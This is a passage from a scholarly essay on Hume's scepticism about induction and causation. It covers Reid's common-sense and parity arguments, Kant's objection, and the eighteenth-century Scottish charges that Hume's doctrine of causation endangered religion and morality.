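Hume complains that the Pyrrhonist's scepticism does no lasting good. He says the Pyrrhonist has no answer when asked what he hopes to achieve. A follower of Copernicus can hope to convince people permanently, and a Stoic can hope to change how they behave. A Pyrrhonist can expect neither, and ought to admit that any lasting effect would be disastrous. This is an objection to living as a Pyrrhonist. It would be a bad argument that the Pyrrhonist is wrong, and Hume does not present it as one. Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, he objects to refuting opinions by their dangerous consequences. He says the Pyrrhonist will eventually join in the laugh against himself, but that his objections still show that people must "act and reason and believe" without being able to satisfy themselves about the foundation of what they do.

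Hume instead recommends mitigated scepticism, which has two parts. The first is modesty. Most people see only one side of a question and find hesitation so uncomfortable that they escape it by insisting more violently on their opinion. If they saw how weak human understanding is even at its best, they would be less sure of themselves and less prejudiced against their opponents. Learned people inclined to arrogance could also benefit from "a small tincture of Pyrrhonism".

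The second part limits inquiry to subjects that fall under daily practice and experience. This rules out much theology and cosmology, but not philosophy, because Hume thinks that philosophical conclusions are "the reflections of common life, methodized and corrected". He asks how we could settle anything about the origin of worlds when we cannot give a satisfactory reason for believing, after a thousand experiments, that a stone will fall.

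It is unclear whether his doubts can support this limit. A global doubt applies equally to every inductive inference, so it should give us no more reason to trust conclusions about stones than conclusions about the origin of the world. Dimech counts the route from extreme to mitigated scepticism among the puzzles of the *Enquiry*. But the text suggests an answer. Hume says we should convince ourselves that the Pyrrhonian doubt has force and that only natural instinct could free us from it. Instinct frees us in the case of stones because we have seen a great many of them fall. Nobody has seen a great many worlds begin, so we have formed no custom that could overcome the doubt about their origin.

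That explains why our beliefs about stones are steadier than our beliefs about creation. To show that they are also better, Hume would have to argue that custom helps determine what we ought to believe, as well as what we do believe.

### Explaining belief and justifying it

Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought custom had any such authority. Garrett reads Hume as doing psychology, and takes the question of what our inferences are "founded on" to be mainly about causes. Cottrell replies with a sentence from the *Sceptical Solution*, where Hume says that when you trace back your reasons for a belief, you must either arrive at something you perceive or remember, or admit that the belief is "entirely without foundation". This would be false if "foundation" meant "cause", since wishful thinking and indoctrination cause many beliefs. So Hume is evaluating beliefs here as well as explaining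 them.

This seems right about the sentence, which separates beliefs that rest on experience from beliefs that do not. But someone could draw that line without thinking that experience itself has any authority. We have to look elsewhere in the text for Hume's view of experience itself, which affects how much he would concede to the opponent who says that his practice refutes his doubts.

Some scholars, including David Owen and Michael Ridge, think that custom gets its authority from being useful. Hume held that personal merit consists of qualities that are useful or agreeable to ourselves or to others. He counted wisdom among them, and he said that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. Nathan Sasser also argues that Hume's response to scepticism gives us only practical reasons. A practical reading fits Hume's complaint that Pyrrhonism does no durable good, and his remark in the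 *Treatise* that if he must be a fool, his follies will at least be "natural and agreeable". It can also easily accommodate the belief in body, since a false belief can be very useful.

On a purely practical reading, the opponent is right that Hume has good reason to go on as he does, but that reason has nothing to do with whether bread will nourish him. But Hume thought we could not believe things at will, so on his view telling people that a belief is useful cannot make them hold it. Practical reasons seem to apply more directly to what people can control, such as whether to spend another evening on sceptical arguments. Practical reasons alone also do not easily explain why Hume preferred philosophy to superstition in every case. He says that superstition is more likely to disturb our lives, and that errors in religion are dangerous while those in philosophy are only ridiculous. That may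 be true in general, but a quiet and comforting superstition would be acceptable by that standard.

Cottrell argues that custom has a natural function, roughly as the heart does. At the end of the *Sceptical Solution*, Hume says that our thoughts match the course of events in the world, which he calls "a kind of pre-established harmony". He adds that the inference from causes to effects is so necessary to our survival that nature would hardly have left it to reason, which is slow, absent in infants and prone to error. Instead, he says, nature gave us an instinct, just as it gave us the use of our limbs without knowledge of the muscles. According to Cottrell, the function of this instinct is to supply reliably true beliefs about ordinary things we have not yet observed, and an inductive inference has warrant (good standing as a way of forming beliefs) if and only if custom is performing that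 function well.

One might object that the function of custom is survival, not truth. Cottrell answers that the heart also exists because it helps us survive, yet we say its function is to circulate the blood. Kevin Meeker objects that Hume dismissed talk of purposes in a letter, asking what the "End of Man" was supposed to be. Cottrell replies that Hume was asking about the purpose of a whole human being, which is much more puzzling than the purpose of a heart or a lung. Meeker's main objection is that a creature might have a faculty whose function was to predict effects without experience. Its predictions would then have warrant, although Hume argues that causal inference must rest on experience. Cottrell answers that Hume was asking about human faculties, and that we evidently lack this one. For example, nobody who sees two smooth slabs of marble touch for the first time expects them to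 stick together.

On this account, Hume's belief about bread has epistemic standing even though he has no argument for it. Cottrell emphasises that a creature can reason with warrant without being able to tell that it does so. The opponent would then be right that Hume is entitled to confidence when he eats bread, but the practice would not be what entitles him, and it would not refute a doubt about whether he can show that custom is reliable. Hume says "we find" that our thoughts have matched the course of nature, and we find this by experience. Practice has a larger role in Hsueh Qu's reading. As Cottrell summarises it, our faculties start with a default justification and gain a further one when investigation finds evidence that they are reliable. Successful practice would then be an epistemic reason to trust custom, but only for someone who already trusts experience enough to count past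 successes as evidence.

The function reading has more trouble explaining the limits Hume sets on inquiry. Cottrell says that custom works as it should only on the objects of common life, because our survival depends on those and not on remote things. This explains why Hume distrusts arguments about the creation of the universe. But Hume also lists astronomy among the proper subjects of inquiry, along with history and chronology, and survival has rarely depended on beliefs about the orbit of Saturn. A defender could say that these sciences extend the methods of common life to new subjects. But then survival no longer determines where inquiry should stop, and the natural theologian may ask why he cannot extend the same methods a little further.

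Soon after the backgammon passage, Hume says that lively reasoning which "mixes itself with some propensity" ought to have our assent, and that other reasoning has no "title to operate upon us". Garrett named this the Title Principle in 1997. It would give Hume a way out of his dilemma. The endless checking of our own reliability is not lively and appeals to no inclination, so we may disregard it without banning all subtle reasoning. Ordinary expectations about bread easily meet the principle's standard, and so does difficult philosophy when we are curious about it.

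If this is Hume's considered view, dinner does more than distract him from his doubts. They lose their claim on his assent when they become cold and strained, while his belief about bread is lively and he is hungry. But they regain that claim when he is back in his study and interested in them again, which we wouldn't expect if they had been refuted. The principle also seems too generous. A gambler on a losing streak may have a very lively idea that his luck has to change, and he certainly has a propensity to believe it. Perhaps lively reasoning about what usually happens to gamblers would correct him, but only if it interested him. Boehm thinks the principle is only one of several sceptical principles that guide Hume, and that the most basic is to accept experience as our ultimate authority. That would deal with the gambler's case, but it assumes the authority of experience, which is what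 the objector and the sceptic were arguing about.

Dimech opposes readings, including Garrett's and Qu's, on which Hume has a substantial answer to the sceptic. He calls Hume's position residual scepticism. Hume accepts that some sceptical problems have no answer, but denies that anyone could give up all belief because of them or would gain by trying. He takes them as a reason to be more moderate. On this reading, the opponent describes Hume's behaviour correctly but does not refute his argument. Hume acts on causal and inductive beliefs like everyone else, and his doubts affect how he conducts inquiries and disputes.

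Dimech's case is strongest on external objects, where Hume plainly endorses neither of the beliefs under discussion. It seems weaker on induction, because there Hume does much more than adjust his attitude. He ends the *Enquiry* by telling us to burn any book of divinity or school metaphysics that contains neither mathematics nor reasoning from experience. This would be a strange thing to say if he thought experience had no more authority than those books.

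The position Millican attributes to Hume, that induction has no independent warrant but does not need any, seems to fit both Hume's doubts and his call to burn books of theology and metaphysics. Hume gives some support for it when he discusses Descartes, who wanted us to establish that our faculties are trustworthy before we use them. Hume says we could establish this only by using those same faculties, so a doubt of that kind would be "entirely incurable" if anyone could really have it. This gives him a reason to refuse Descartes' demand, and the reason does not depend on how he behaves in everyday life. But it does not answer the sceptic's argument about bread or show that the next loaf will be nourishing.

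## Reid's defence of common sense and Kant's complaint

Hume went on believing that bread would nourish him after deciding that no argument supported the belief. Thomas Reid (1710–1796), a Scottish minister who became a professor at Aberdeen and then at Glasgow, thought a philosopher in that position should keep the belief and give up the doubts. He made his case in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764) and developed it in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). By common sense he meant the judgements that human nature leads us to make without reasoning, such as that the tree outside the window exists.

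Reid had once been much closer to the sceptics. In his introduction to the critical edition of the *Inquiry*, Derek Brookes says Reid once accepted the whole system of George Berkeley, who held that only minds and their ideas exist. Reading Hume's *Treatise* changed his mind. Reid thought Hume had reasoned correctly from the premise that we are directly aware only of our own sensations and ideas. Since he could not accept the conclusion, he eventually rejected the premise, and in 1758 he read the Aberdeen Philosophical Society a paper attacking it. If Reid was right, Hume's argument about the table fails, because it assumes that what seems to shrink as we walk away is only an image of the table.

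Reid had no comparable objection to Hume's argument about bread. In both the *Inquiry* and the *Essays*, he agrees with Hume that our belief that nature will remain regular does not come from reasoning. His defence of induction therefore has to rest on more general arguments about what we may believe without a reason.

### The man who distrusts his senses

In the sixth chapter of the *Inquiry*, Reid imagines a sceptic urging him to throw off his belief in external objects. He answers first that he can't, because perception carries his belief along as irresistibly as gravity holds him to the earth. Magnus, in *Reid's Defense of Common Sense*, thinks this gives Reid a reason not to try, much as the impossibility of perpetual motion is a reason not to try building a perpetual motion machine. But people are often wrong about what they are unable to doubt. Some have said that they could not doubt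 God's existence, and others that they could not doubt Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which mathematicians later learned to do without.

Reid next answers that throwing off the belief would be imprudent even if he could do it. He imagines that Nature means to deceive him with false appearances, and that he is clever enough to find her out and resolves not to believe his senses. He then breaks his nose against a post, steps into a dirty gutter, and "after twenty such wise and rational actions" ends up in a madhouse. He would rather be one of the credulous fools whom Nature deceives.

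Peter Baumann reads Reid's argument as decision theory. If there is an external world, people who trust their senses will injure themselves less often than people who don't. If there is no external world, the choice makes little difference. So trusting the senses is never worse than distrusting them, and sometimes better. Magnus objects that nobody knows what any action would lead to if there were no external world, so we cannot assume that the two policies would do equally well. He also points out that in Reid's story Nature really is deceiving us, and Reid still recommends going along with her.

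The story of the post gives Reid only a practical reason to trust his senses, because a reason to trust them even if they mislead us cannot also be a reason to think that they are accurate. The story may also target the wrong view. William Hamilton, who edited Reid in the nineteenth century, complains in a note printed in *The Philosophy of Reid* that accidents like walking into a post are "not a fair consequence of Idealism". A follower of Berkeley thinks that the post is a collection of ideas, but he still expects pain if he keeps walking, so he steps aside like anyone else. The person who gets hurt has stopped expecting blows to follow the sight of posts. He has given up induction, and Hume had already said that nobody could survive doing that.

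### Why Reid calls the sceptic inconsistent

Reid also uses the post to question whether sceptics mean what they say. If a man claims to distrust his senses and yet keeps out of harm's way, Reid suspects that he "either acts the hypocrite, or imposes upon himself". Magnus notes that "imposes upon himself" meant "deceives himself" in Reid's English. Reid compares belief to a pair of scales and says that if the sceptic's scales were evenly balanced, no rule of prudence could direct his actions.

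Reid is partly right. A walker who thought a post as likely to be in one spot as in any other would have no reason to go left instead of right. Real walkers go round the posts they see and through the gaps between them, so they evidently think posts are likelier in some places than in others, though, like Carneades' man jumping over the coil, they need not be at all confident. Reid's test would therefore count against someone who claimed to have no opinion either way, but not against Hume, who said that custom gives him the same expectations as everybody else.

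Reid had a better complaint against the Hume of the *Treatise*, who in his study was ready to reject all belief and recovered it over backgammon. Reid sided with those who think they ought to have "the same belief in solitude and in company". In *The Philosophy of Common Sense* (1895), a lecture given at Glasgow, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that Reid was mainly asking the philosopher to make his own beliefs consistent, rather than to agree with the crowd. The philosopher already shares most of the crowd's beliefs, because he was a man before he was a philosopher. Ordinary people can put up with some inconsistency as long as it causes them no trouble, but Sidgwick thought removing it was part of a philosopher's job.

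This demand seems fair when made of someone who believes in the table at dinner and disbelieves in it afterwards without learning anything new. It is less clear what it requires of the Hume of the *Enquiry*. He believes that the next loaf will nourish him and that he has no argument for this. Both beliefs can be true, and he can hold both whether he is alone or with other people.

### Reason and perception from the same shop

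Reid considers a sceptic who tells him that reason is the only judge of truth, so he should give up every opinion that reason does not support. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception. Both, he says, came "out of the same shop", and if their maker gave him one faulty faculty, nothing would stop that maker from giving him another.

Magnus sets out three options. If we trust all our natural faculties, we have some warrant for believing in what we seem to see and remember, which rules out radical doubt about the senses. If we trust none of them, we have no grounds for believing or doubting anything. If we trust only some, we need a reason for the choice, and mistakes by the senses are not reason enough to distrust them, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic. Reid adds in the *Essays* that we usually correct mistakes about objects of sense by looking more carefully,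 not by reasoning.

Sceptics usually take the third option, but memory makes it hard to maintain. As Sidgwick says in presenting Reid's case, any reasoning beyond the simplest requires us to remember the earlier steps. So a philosopher who follows a long argument to the conclusion that he should trust only reason has also been trusting his memory. Magnus points out that Descartes also has to trust his memory when he doubts whether he is awake, because he doubts it on the grounds that he remembers having had convincing dreams.

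The argument does not work against someone who distrusts both reason and perception. Reid admits that nobody could argue such a person out of his position, and that we must leave him to enjoy his scepticism. Magnus compares the result to a mathematical proof that one set of axioms is consistent if another is. Reid shows that we should trust our senses if we trust our reason, but he does not show that we should trust our reason.

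Reid's parity argument requires only that we have no better grounds for trusting reason than for trusting perception. It does not depend on God's honesty, though Norman Daniels read Reid that way and the talk of a shop and an artist may suggest it. Reid did believe that a benevolent God made our faculties. But he criticised Descartes for using reason to prove God's existence and then using God to vouch for our faculties, because the proof already assumes that reason is reliable.

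One could object that faculties with the same origin need not be equally good, just as a workshop might make excellent clocks and poor barometers. But we would discover that by testing the instruments, and we can test our faculties only by using those same faculties. The objection does show that the trust Reid recommends has to be provisional, since a barometer that keeps indicating fair weather during storms no longer deserves our trust, whoever made it.

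Hume thought the shrinking table was such a failure, so Reid has to answer the example itself. As Sidgwick tells it, Reid replies that geometry lets us predict exactly how large a real table of fixed size will look from any distance, and that it does look that size. The shrinking appearance is therefore what we should expect if we are seeing the table. Reid asks whether a false belief of the uneducated could explain so many phenomena by luck. This is a good reply to someone who doubts external objects but trusts experience, though a record of successful predictions will not impress someone who doubts induction.

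### What the conduct of life requires

The later book deals more directly with induction. In *Judgment*, the sixth of the *Essays*, Reid asks how people can settle disagreements about first principles, beliefs we do not derive from others. He thinks we cannot prove a first principle directly but can confirm one indirectly. We may show that someone who rejects it already accepts others on the same footing, which is the parity argument again. Reid also gives weight to widespread agreement and to beliefs that appear in children too early to have been taught.

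The last mark on Reid's list concerns practice. Some opinions are so necessary in the conduct of life that anyone without them would act absurdly in endless ways. Reid says we may safely take such an opinion for a first principle when we can give no other reason for it. This condition separates first principles from the many necessary beliefs that rest on something else. A carter needs to believe that a bridge will hold, for example, but his belief rests on having seen other carts cross it.

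Reid applies the test to the principle that whatever begins to exist has a cause. He agrees with Hume that philosophers have not proved it. He also denies that we learned it from experience, because experience shows us only what happens, not what must happen, and because we never discover the causes of most of the changes we see. In any large household, he says, much of the mischief is never traced to anyone. If we went by experience alone, we would have to conclude that nobody did it, yet even a child whose top has gone missing knows that somebody took it.

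He then imagines a coroner's jury investigating the death of a man found on the highway with a fractured skull and no watch or money. The jurors have to decide whether the death was an accident, suicide or murder. One of them, a disciple of Hume, insists that they first consider whether it had any cause at all. Reid thinks nobody could act with ordinary prudence while treating that as an open question.

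Reid treats the regularity of nature in much the same way. One of his first principles, a version of the uniformity principle, is that what happens in nature will probably be like what has happened in similar circumstances. Without it, he says, a hundred years of experience would make us no wiser about the future, and no means would be fit for any end. He credits Hume with being the first to ask what this belief rests on, and with showing beyond dispute that it rests neither on reasoning nor on the kind of self-evidence that mathematical axioms have. But everyone holds the belief because of the way the human mind is made, and for Reid that is enough to make it a first principle. As we grow up we learn to apply it more carefully, by separating the circumstances an event depended on from those that merely accompanied it. Sometimes one trial is enough. Once experimenters had found that mercury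 becomes solid in extreme cold, they had good reason to think that the same cold would always have that effect.

The test identifies fairly well which beliefs human life depends on, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to truth. The first is that it tends to support less than Reid takes from it. The jury needs to assume that this man's death had a cause, and perhaps that violent deaths always do, but not that every event has one. Many physicists now think that nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom decays, and this has not required coroners to change their methods. Likewise, a person can buy bread and cross bridges if nature is regular enough in his neighbourhood, whatever happens elsewhere.

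The other weakness is that a belief may be necessary to us and still be false. Reid thinks a good Creator would not have made us like that, but he cannot use this as a premise without giving up his criticism of Descartes. His word "safely" is ambiguous, because it may be safe to act on an opinion, in the sense that we will do worse without it, even if it is not safe to conclude that the opinion is true.

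### Kant's complaint

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that this line of argument missed Hume's question. In the preface to the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), he says that it is painful to see how completely Reid, James Oswald, James Beattie and Joseph Priestley misunderstood it. Hume had asked where the concept of cause comes from. If reason produces it independently of experience, it may be valid even for things that nobody could ever experience. If it comes from habit, we are mistaking a compulsion in ourselves for a necessity in things. Kant complained that Hume's opponents took for granted what Hume had doubted, and heatedly proved that the concept was useful and indispensable to our knowledge of nature, which Hume had never doubted.

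This is right about what Hume doubted. In a letter of 1754, Hume protested that he had never asserted anything so absurd as that something might arise without a cause. He had claimed only that our certainty that this cannot happen came from neither intuition nor demonstration. Reid's sceptical juror is therefore not much like Hume, who would have agreed with the other eleven jurors that someone had killed the victim.

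Kant also accused Hume's opponents of appealing to the common sense of mankind because it spared them from looking further into the nature of reason. Sidgwick doubted that Kant had ever read Reid. Kant had listed Reid, whom Sidgwick considered an original thinker, with Oswald, whom he called a theological pamphleteer. Sidgwick guessed that Kant had found the names together in Priestley's hostile book about all three Scots. Sidgwick also cited Hume in Reid's defence. Hume had read parts of the *Inquiry* before publication, rather unwillingly, and had grumbled that parsons should stick to worrying one another. He then wrote to Reid, calling the work "so deeply philosophical", and said that if Reid had cleared up these subjects he would claim a share of the credit, since his own errors had led Reid to re-examine principles that everyone had accepted.

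Sidgwick defended Reid on some points but thought he relied far too much on the ridiculousness of Hume's conclusions. People laughed at Copernicus and Darwin, and their laughter was evidence only that a new opinion conflicted with an old one.

His defence succeeds for external objects, where Reid found a premise to attack. But Kant's complaint was about causation, and there Reid mostly accepted Hume's reasoning and appealed to human nature and the needs of life. Sidgwick partly explains the mismatch by saying that Kant was answering the *Enquiry*, in which Hume assures his readers that his expectations are as firm as ever, while Reid was answering the *Treatise*, in which Hume claims he can dissolve the most convincing demonstration.

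Hume came to see the matter in a similar way, though he was less courteous about it. In October 1775 he sent his printer, William Strahan, an advertisement to go at the front of the volume containing the *Enquiry*. It disowned the *Treatise* as a juvenile work, complained that his critics had directed all their criticism at it, and asked readers to judge his philosophy by the later writings alone. He told Strahan that this was "a compleat Answer to Dr Reid", and to Beattie, about whom he was much ruder. Millican takes the remark seriously, though it may look like an evasion because the argument about bread is in both books. He reads it as a claim that the position of the *Enquiry* escapes Reid's criticisms, and the text gives this some support. The *Enquiry* leaves out the argument that endless checking would destroy all belief, and Hume no longer swings between despair in his study and good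 spirits at dinner. It therefore offers much less evidence for the charge that he believed different things in solitude and in company.

### Parity and Hume's question

Kant's complaint succeeds against the story of the post. The story shows that we need to trust our senses and our expectations, which Hume had already said, but it doesn't show what entitles us to do so. The complaint also succeeds against the test in the *Essays*, unless there is some further reason to think that beliefs we cannot do without tend to be true.

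The parity argument does better because it concerns the standard by which we judge beliefs. The conclusion that we have no right to expect bread to nourish us follows from Hume's argument only if such a belief needs support from reason. Reid can ask why it needs that support when the belief that past loaves nourished us does not. The belief about past loaves comes from memory, and Hume accepts memory and the senses without asking for an argument. A sceptic who demands an argument for induction but not for memory should explain the difference.

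If this works, it gives induction a standing that does not depend on its usefulness. Magnus describes the result as a theory of evidence, on which we should presume that the beliefs our natural faculties give us are true until something counts against them. This resembles Crispin Wright's view that we are entitled to the uniformity principle. It does not refute Hume as Millican reads him, because on that reading Hume never thought induction needed support from reason. The philosopher Thomas Brown is supposed to have joked that Reid shouted that we must believe in an external world and whispered that we can give no reason for the belief, while Hume shouted that we can give no reason for it and whispered that we must believe it.

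Kant would still have asked where the concept of cause comes from, and Reid's answer, that it belongs to our constitution, would not have satisfied him. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant discusses the view that our Creator implanted such ways of thinking in us and arranged for nature to agree with them. He replies that I could then say only that I am made in such a way that I must think of cause and effect as connected, which is exactly what the sceptic wants to hear. Reid could have answered that Kant reached his own theory by reasoning, that reason also belongs to our constitution, and that Kant was no more able than anyone else to check it from outside.

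That reply may be enough to defend our trust in causal beliefs about bread and posts, but it doesn't help with Kant's question about how far the concept of cause extends. Reid thought we could reason from the principle of causation and the signs of design in nature to God as the author of the world. Kant held that the principle is valid only for things we could experience, and Hume thought that custom gives us no guidance about the origin of worlds. Parity cannot settle this dispute, because it allows us to trust our faculties only where nothing counts against them, and Hume and Kant both argued that something does count against them beyond experience.

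## The charge that doubt about causation is dangerous

Reid and many of his contemporaries argued for God's existence from the principle that whatever begins to exist has a cause. They could easily take a doubt about that principle for an attack on religion, and many of them thought morality depended on religion. Hume's opponents therefore had another way to appeal to practice, which was to say that people who accepted his doubts would live badly, whether or not anyone could live by them consistently. They made this charge in three Scottish disputes between 1745 and 1805, two of them over university posts.

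### Hume's candidacy in 1745

In 1744 John Coutts, the Lord Provost of Edinburgh, expected the university's chair of ethics and pneumatical philosophy to fall vacant and encouraged Hume to apply. Pneumatics was the study of minds and covered the existence and attributes of God. The town council made the appointment, but the city's ministers had a right to advise it. McRobert (2005) argues in *How Hume Became a Sceptic* that Hume's most determined opponents were academics. William Wishart, the principal of the university, warned the council of Hume's "Heresy, Deism, Scepticism and Atheism", and Francis Hutcheson, the professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, also opposed him.

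Someone, perhaps Wishart, circulated a set of extracts from the *Treatise* with a list of accusations headed "Sum of the Charge". Hume's supporters published his reply in May 1745. Hume, in *A Letter from a Gentleman to His Friend in Edinburgh*, writes as though he were only a friend of the book's author, and says that he composed the letter in one morning without a copy of the *Treatise*. He reproduces all six accusations:

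1. Universal scepticism, since the author doubts everything except his own existence and thinks it folly to believe anything with certainty.
2. Principles leading to "downright Atheism", since he denies the doctrine of causes and effects.
3. Errors about God's existence, since he says that we have no distinct idea of existence to join to our idea of God.
4. Errors about God's being the first cause and prime mover of the universe.
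5. Denying that the soul is immaterial, and the consequences of that denial.
6. Undermining morality, since he makes the difference between right and wrong an artificial one that arises from human conventions.

The accuser explained how a doubt about causes could lead to atheism. The argument for a supreme cause starts from and depends on the causal maxim, that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. Hume had argued that the maxim is neither self-evident nor demonstrable. He had also said that we have no idea of power in any object, which seemed to leave us with no idea of an all-powerful being.

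Hume replied that he had questioned a kind of proof, not the maxim itself. Philosophers of the time divided evidence into intuitive, demonstrative, sensible and moral. Moral evidence, which had no special connection with ethics, was the kind we have that all men must die or that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume said that the causal maxim rests on moral evidence, and that moral certainty "may reach as high a Degree of Assurance as Mathematical". He added that even denying the maxim would damage only one argument for God, that of the English theologian Samuel Clarke. The argument from the order of nature would remain as strong, he said, because experience teaches us to infer an architect from a building, and we can infer a divine architect from the universe in the same way.

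The distinction between a claim and a particular proof of it is fair, and Hume still relied on it in 1754, when he denied ever having said that something could arise without a cause. But "assurance" describes how sure people are. Hume had also argued that no reasoning supports our conclusions from experience, so the accuser could reply that Hume had left the maxim supported only by people's confidence in it. Reid's point that we never discover the causes of many changes also makes experience look like poor support for the maxim. Hume's remark about the divine architect is harder to defend, because he had seen many buildings being built but had never seen a universe being made. Three years later, in the *Enquiry*, he asked how we could settle anything about the origin of worlds. The accuser misdescribed the *Treatise*, but he had some reason to think that its account of causation threatened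 the arguments for God.

Hume answers the charge of universal scepticism by saying that a philosopher who claims to doubt his senses is plainly not in earnest, and does not recommend his doubts as standards of judgement and action. Nobody can keep up a universal doubt, and the first trivial accident will destroy it. But he thinks scepticism does make people more modest about their faculties. He even says this modesty serves piety, since heretics such as the Arians and Deists go wrong by trusting human reason too much. So he says both that extravagant doubt "really affects nothing" and that it makes people more modest. He can hold both if a passing doubt can leave a lasting change of attitude, which is roughly what he later said about mitigated scepticism. But then he has to defend his doubts by saying that their effects are good, since he can no longer say that they have none.

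Hume expected his contemporaries to find the sixth charge the most serious. He answers that he denied only that reason discovers right and wrong in the way it discovers mathematical truths. When he called justice artificial, he meant that it requires people to reflect on the interests of society as well as follow an instinct. In the same sense, he says, sucking is natural to human beings and speech is artificial.

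The *Letter* did little to help Hume, and in June 1745 the council elected William Cleghorn, who had been deputising for the previous professor. According to the University of Edinburgh's *David Hume's Failed Application for Chair of Moral Philosophy, 1745*, the clergy suspected Hume of atheism and of sympathy with the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled Stuarts. McRobert also mentions rivalries within the governing Whig party. We therefore cannot tell from the result how many councillors accepted the philosophical argument against him.

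### Beattie on the foundations of virtue

James Beattie, a professor at Aberdeen who drew heavily on Reid, made the charge more general in *An Essay on the Nature and Immutability of Truth* (1770). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Beattie*, he thought that common sense perceives certain truths without proof, and that all sound reasoning depends on them as geometry depends on its axioms. These truths include the causal maxim, the uniformity of nature, and the general reliability of our senses and of human testimony. If they are false, Beattie says, "all science, truth, and virtue, are vain".

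In Beattie's view, a sceptic who undermines axioms such as the causal maxim also undermines everything that depends on them, including religion and virtue, even without arguing against any particular duty. The causal maxim supports the argument for a first cause, and trust in testimony supports belief in miracles.

But this explains only how people might lose their justification for being virtuous. For scepticism to corrupt them, they would also have to behave worse as a result, and Beattie's own account of common sense makes that unlikely. He says we can recognise its principles partly by our natural and irresistible inclination to believe them, which no argument can destroy. If so, Hume's readers will go on believing that every event has a cause and that bread will nourish them. Beattie could reply that scepticism weakens only the conclusions people draw from these principles, such as that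 God exists. But people would still believe the principles that support those conclusions, so he would need some other explanation of how scepticism corrupts them.

The book sold very well, and the Crown gave Beattie a pension of £200 a year. Hume called the book "a horrible large lie in Octavo".

### A note in a book about heat

In 1805 Edinburgh's ministers brought a similar charge against John Leslie, a mathematician and physicist who had applied for the university's chair of mathematics. His 1804 book, *An Experimental Inquiry into the Nature and Propagation of Heat*, criticised Newton's suggestion that an invisible ether might explain gravitation. In an endnote, Leslie praised Hume as the first person to treat causation "in a truly philosophic manner" and wrote that the relation of cause and effect is at bottom only "a constant and invariable sequence". On this view, a physicist who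 has found a regular sequence need not imagine a hidden medium that joins its parts. McRobert reads the note as a methodological warning to physicists against assuming causes without evidence.

The ministers' own candidate was a clergyman called Thomas Macknight. Dugald Stewart, the professor of moral philosophy, and John Playfair, who was giving up the mathematics chair for another, had already objected to combining a professorship with a church post. The ministers then took up Leslie's note, saying that he had joined Hume in denying any necessary connection that implied "an operating principle in the cause", and so had laid a foundation for rejecting every argument from God's works to God's existence or attributes.

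The ministers' charge went further than the charge of 1745. Hume had answered his earlier accuser that the argument from the order of nature survived whether or not the causal maxim did. The ministers thought that this argument would fail too if causes had no power to produce their effects, because the world could not then be evidence of a power that produced it.

Leslie told the ministers in a letter that his note concerned only physical causes, and he condemned Hume's use of the same principles against the argument for God. They did not believe him, and they did not tell the council about the letter. Stewart defended him by separating two senses of "cause". In physics, he argued, a cause is only what we constantly observe before an effect, and many respected theologians had said the same. We cannot observe whatever necessarily connects the two, and Stewart thought that it was God. He also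 argued that the ministers' own view was open to their charge. If physical things contain an operating principle that binds them necessarily to their effects, the universe seems to run without God, the doctrine for which Spinoza was notorious.

Thomas Brown, who was then in his twenties and later held the Edinburgh chair of moral philosophy, defended Hume as well as Leslie. In a pamphlet of 1805, *Observations on the Nature and Tendency of the Doctrine of Mr. Hume*, Brown set out to show that Hume's theory was compatible with belief in God. He divided it into five propositions, which McRobert quotes. In brief, they are:

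1. We cannot discover before experience what causes what.
2. Even after experience, we cannot discover it by reason.
3. The relation of cause and effect is therefore something that we only believe in.
4. We believe that two things are so related only after we have found them regularly together.
5. The belief arises because the mind passes easily from the idea of one to the idea of the other, which becomes more vivid.

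Brown accepted the first three propositions but not the last two, which give Hume's account of how the belief arises. Brown thought it came from instinct. He argued that all reasoning must assume something without proof, and that Hume had merely identified what we assume when we reason about matters of fact. The same conclusions follow from a belief whether it comes from perception, reason or instinct, so a person who believes by instinct that every change has a cause can still use that belief to argue for God. In an expanded edition the next year, Brown said we could adopt this analysis "without any fear of losing a single argument for the existence of God".

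Brown is right that an argument does not fail just because one of its premises rests on instinct. Belief in God is also consistent with all five propositions, since none of them denies that God exists. But Brown's claim that no argument for God would be lost is much easier to defend because he rejected the fourth and fifth. That lets him appeal to an instinct that needs no repetition, which might extend to the origin of the universe, where Hume thought that custom gives us no guidance.

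The council elected Leslie in March 1805. The ministers then took the case through the church courts to the General Assembly, the highest body in the Church of Scotland, which debated it for two days in May. Morrell (2004) reports in *Leslie, Sir John* that the Assembly voted by 96 to 84 to drop the matter, which left Leslie in his chair. Morrell describes this as a victory for the evangelical party over its traditional opponents, the moderates, who had brought the charge. So the vote was at least partly about church politics. The philosophical dispute continued, and Mary Shepherd later joined it with a reply to Hume and his followers.

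### Danger and absurdity

Hume's opponents tended to treat the danger of his doctrine as a reason to think it false. In the eighth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that no method of reasoning is more common in philosophical disputes, or more blameworthy, than this one. He writes that an opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, but that an opinion may be "of dangerous consequence" without being false.

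The "consequences" of an opinion can be what it implies or what happens when people believe it. If an opinion implies something that cannot be true, the opinion cannot be true either, because true statements never imply false ones. But the harm that comes from believing an opinion is no reason to think it false. For example, a true report that a bank is short of cash may start a run on the bank and ruin its customers.

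The charge of atheism relied on both meanings. If Hume's doctrine implied that there is no God, someone who knew on other grounds that God exists could fairly conclude that the doctrine was false. But removing one proof of a claim does not imply that the claim is false. A prosecutor who loses a witness has a weaker case, but the loss does not show that the defendant is innocent. Hume complained in the *Letter* that his accuser had inferred atheism from the loss of one proof and then attributed it to him as his own opinion.

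Hume's rule needs a qualification, since some beliefs are harmful because they are false. If people who believe a certain mushroom is edible keep falling ill after eating it, their illness is evidence against the belief. Hume's wording allows for this, as he says only that a dangerous opinion is not *certainly* false. His critics feared a different kind of harm, that his readers would lose their religion and then their morals. This might happen whether or not there is more to causation than regular sequence.

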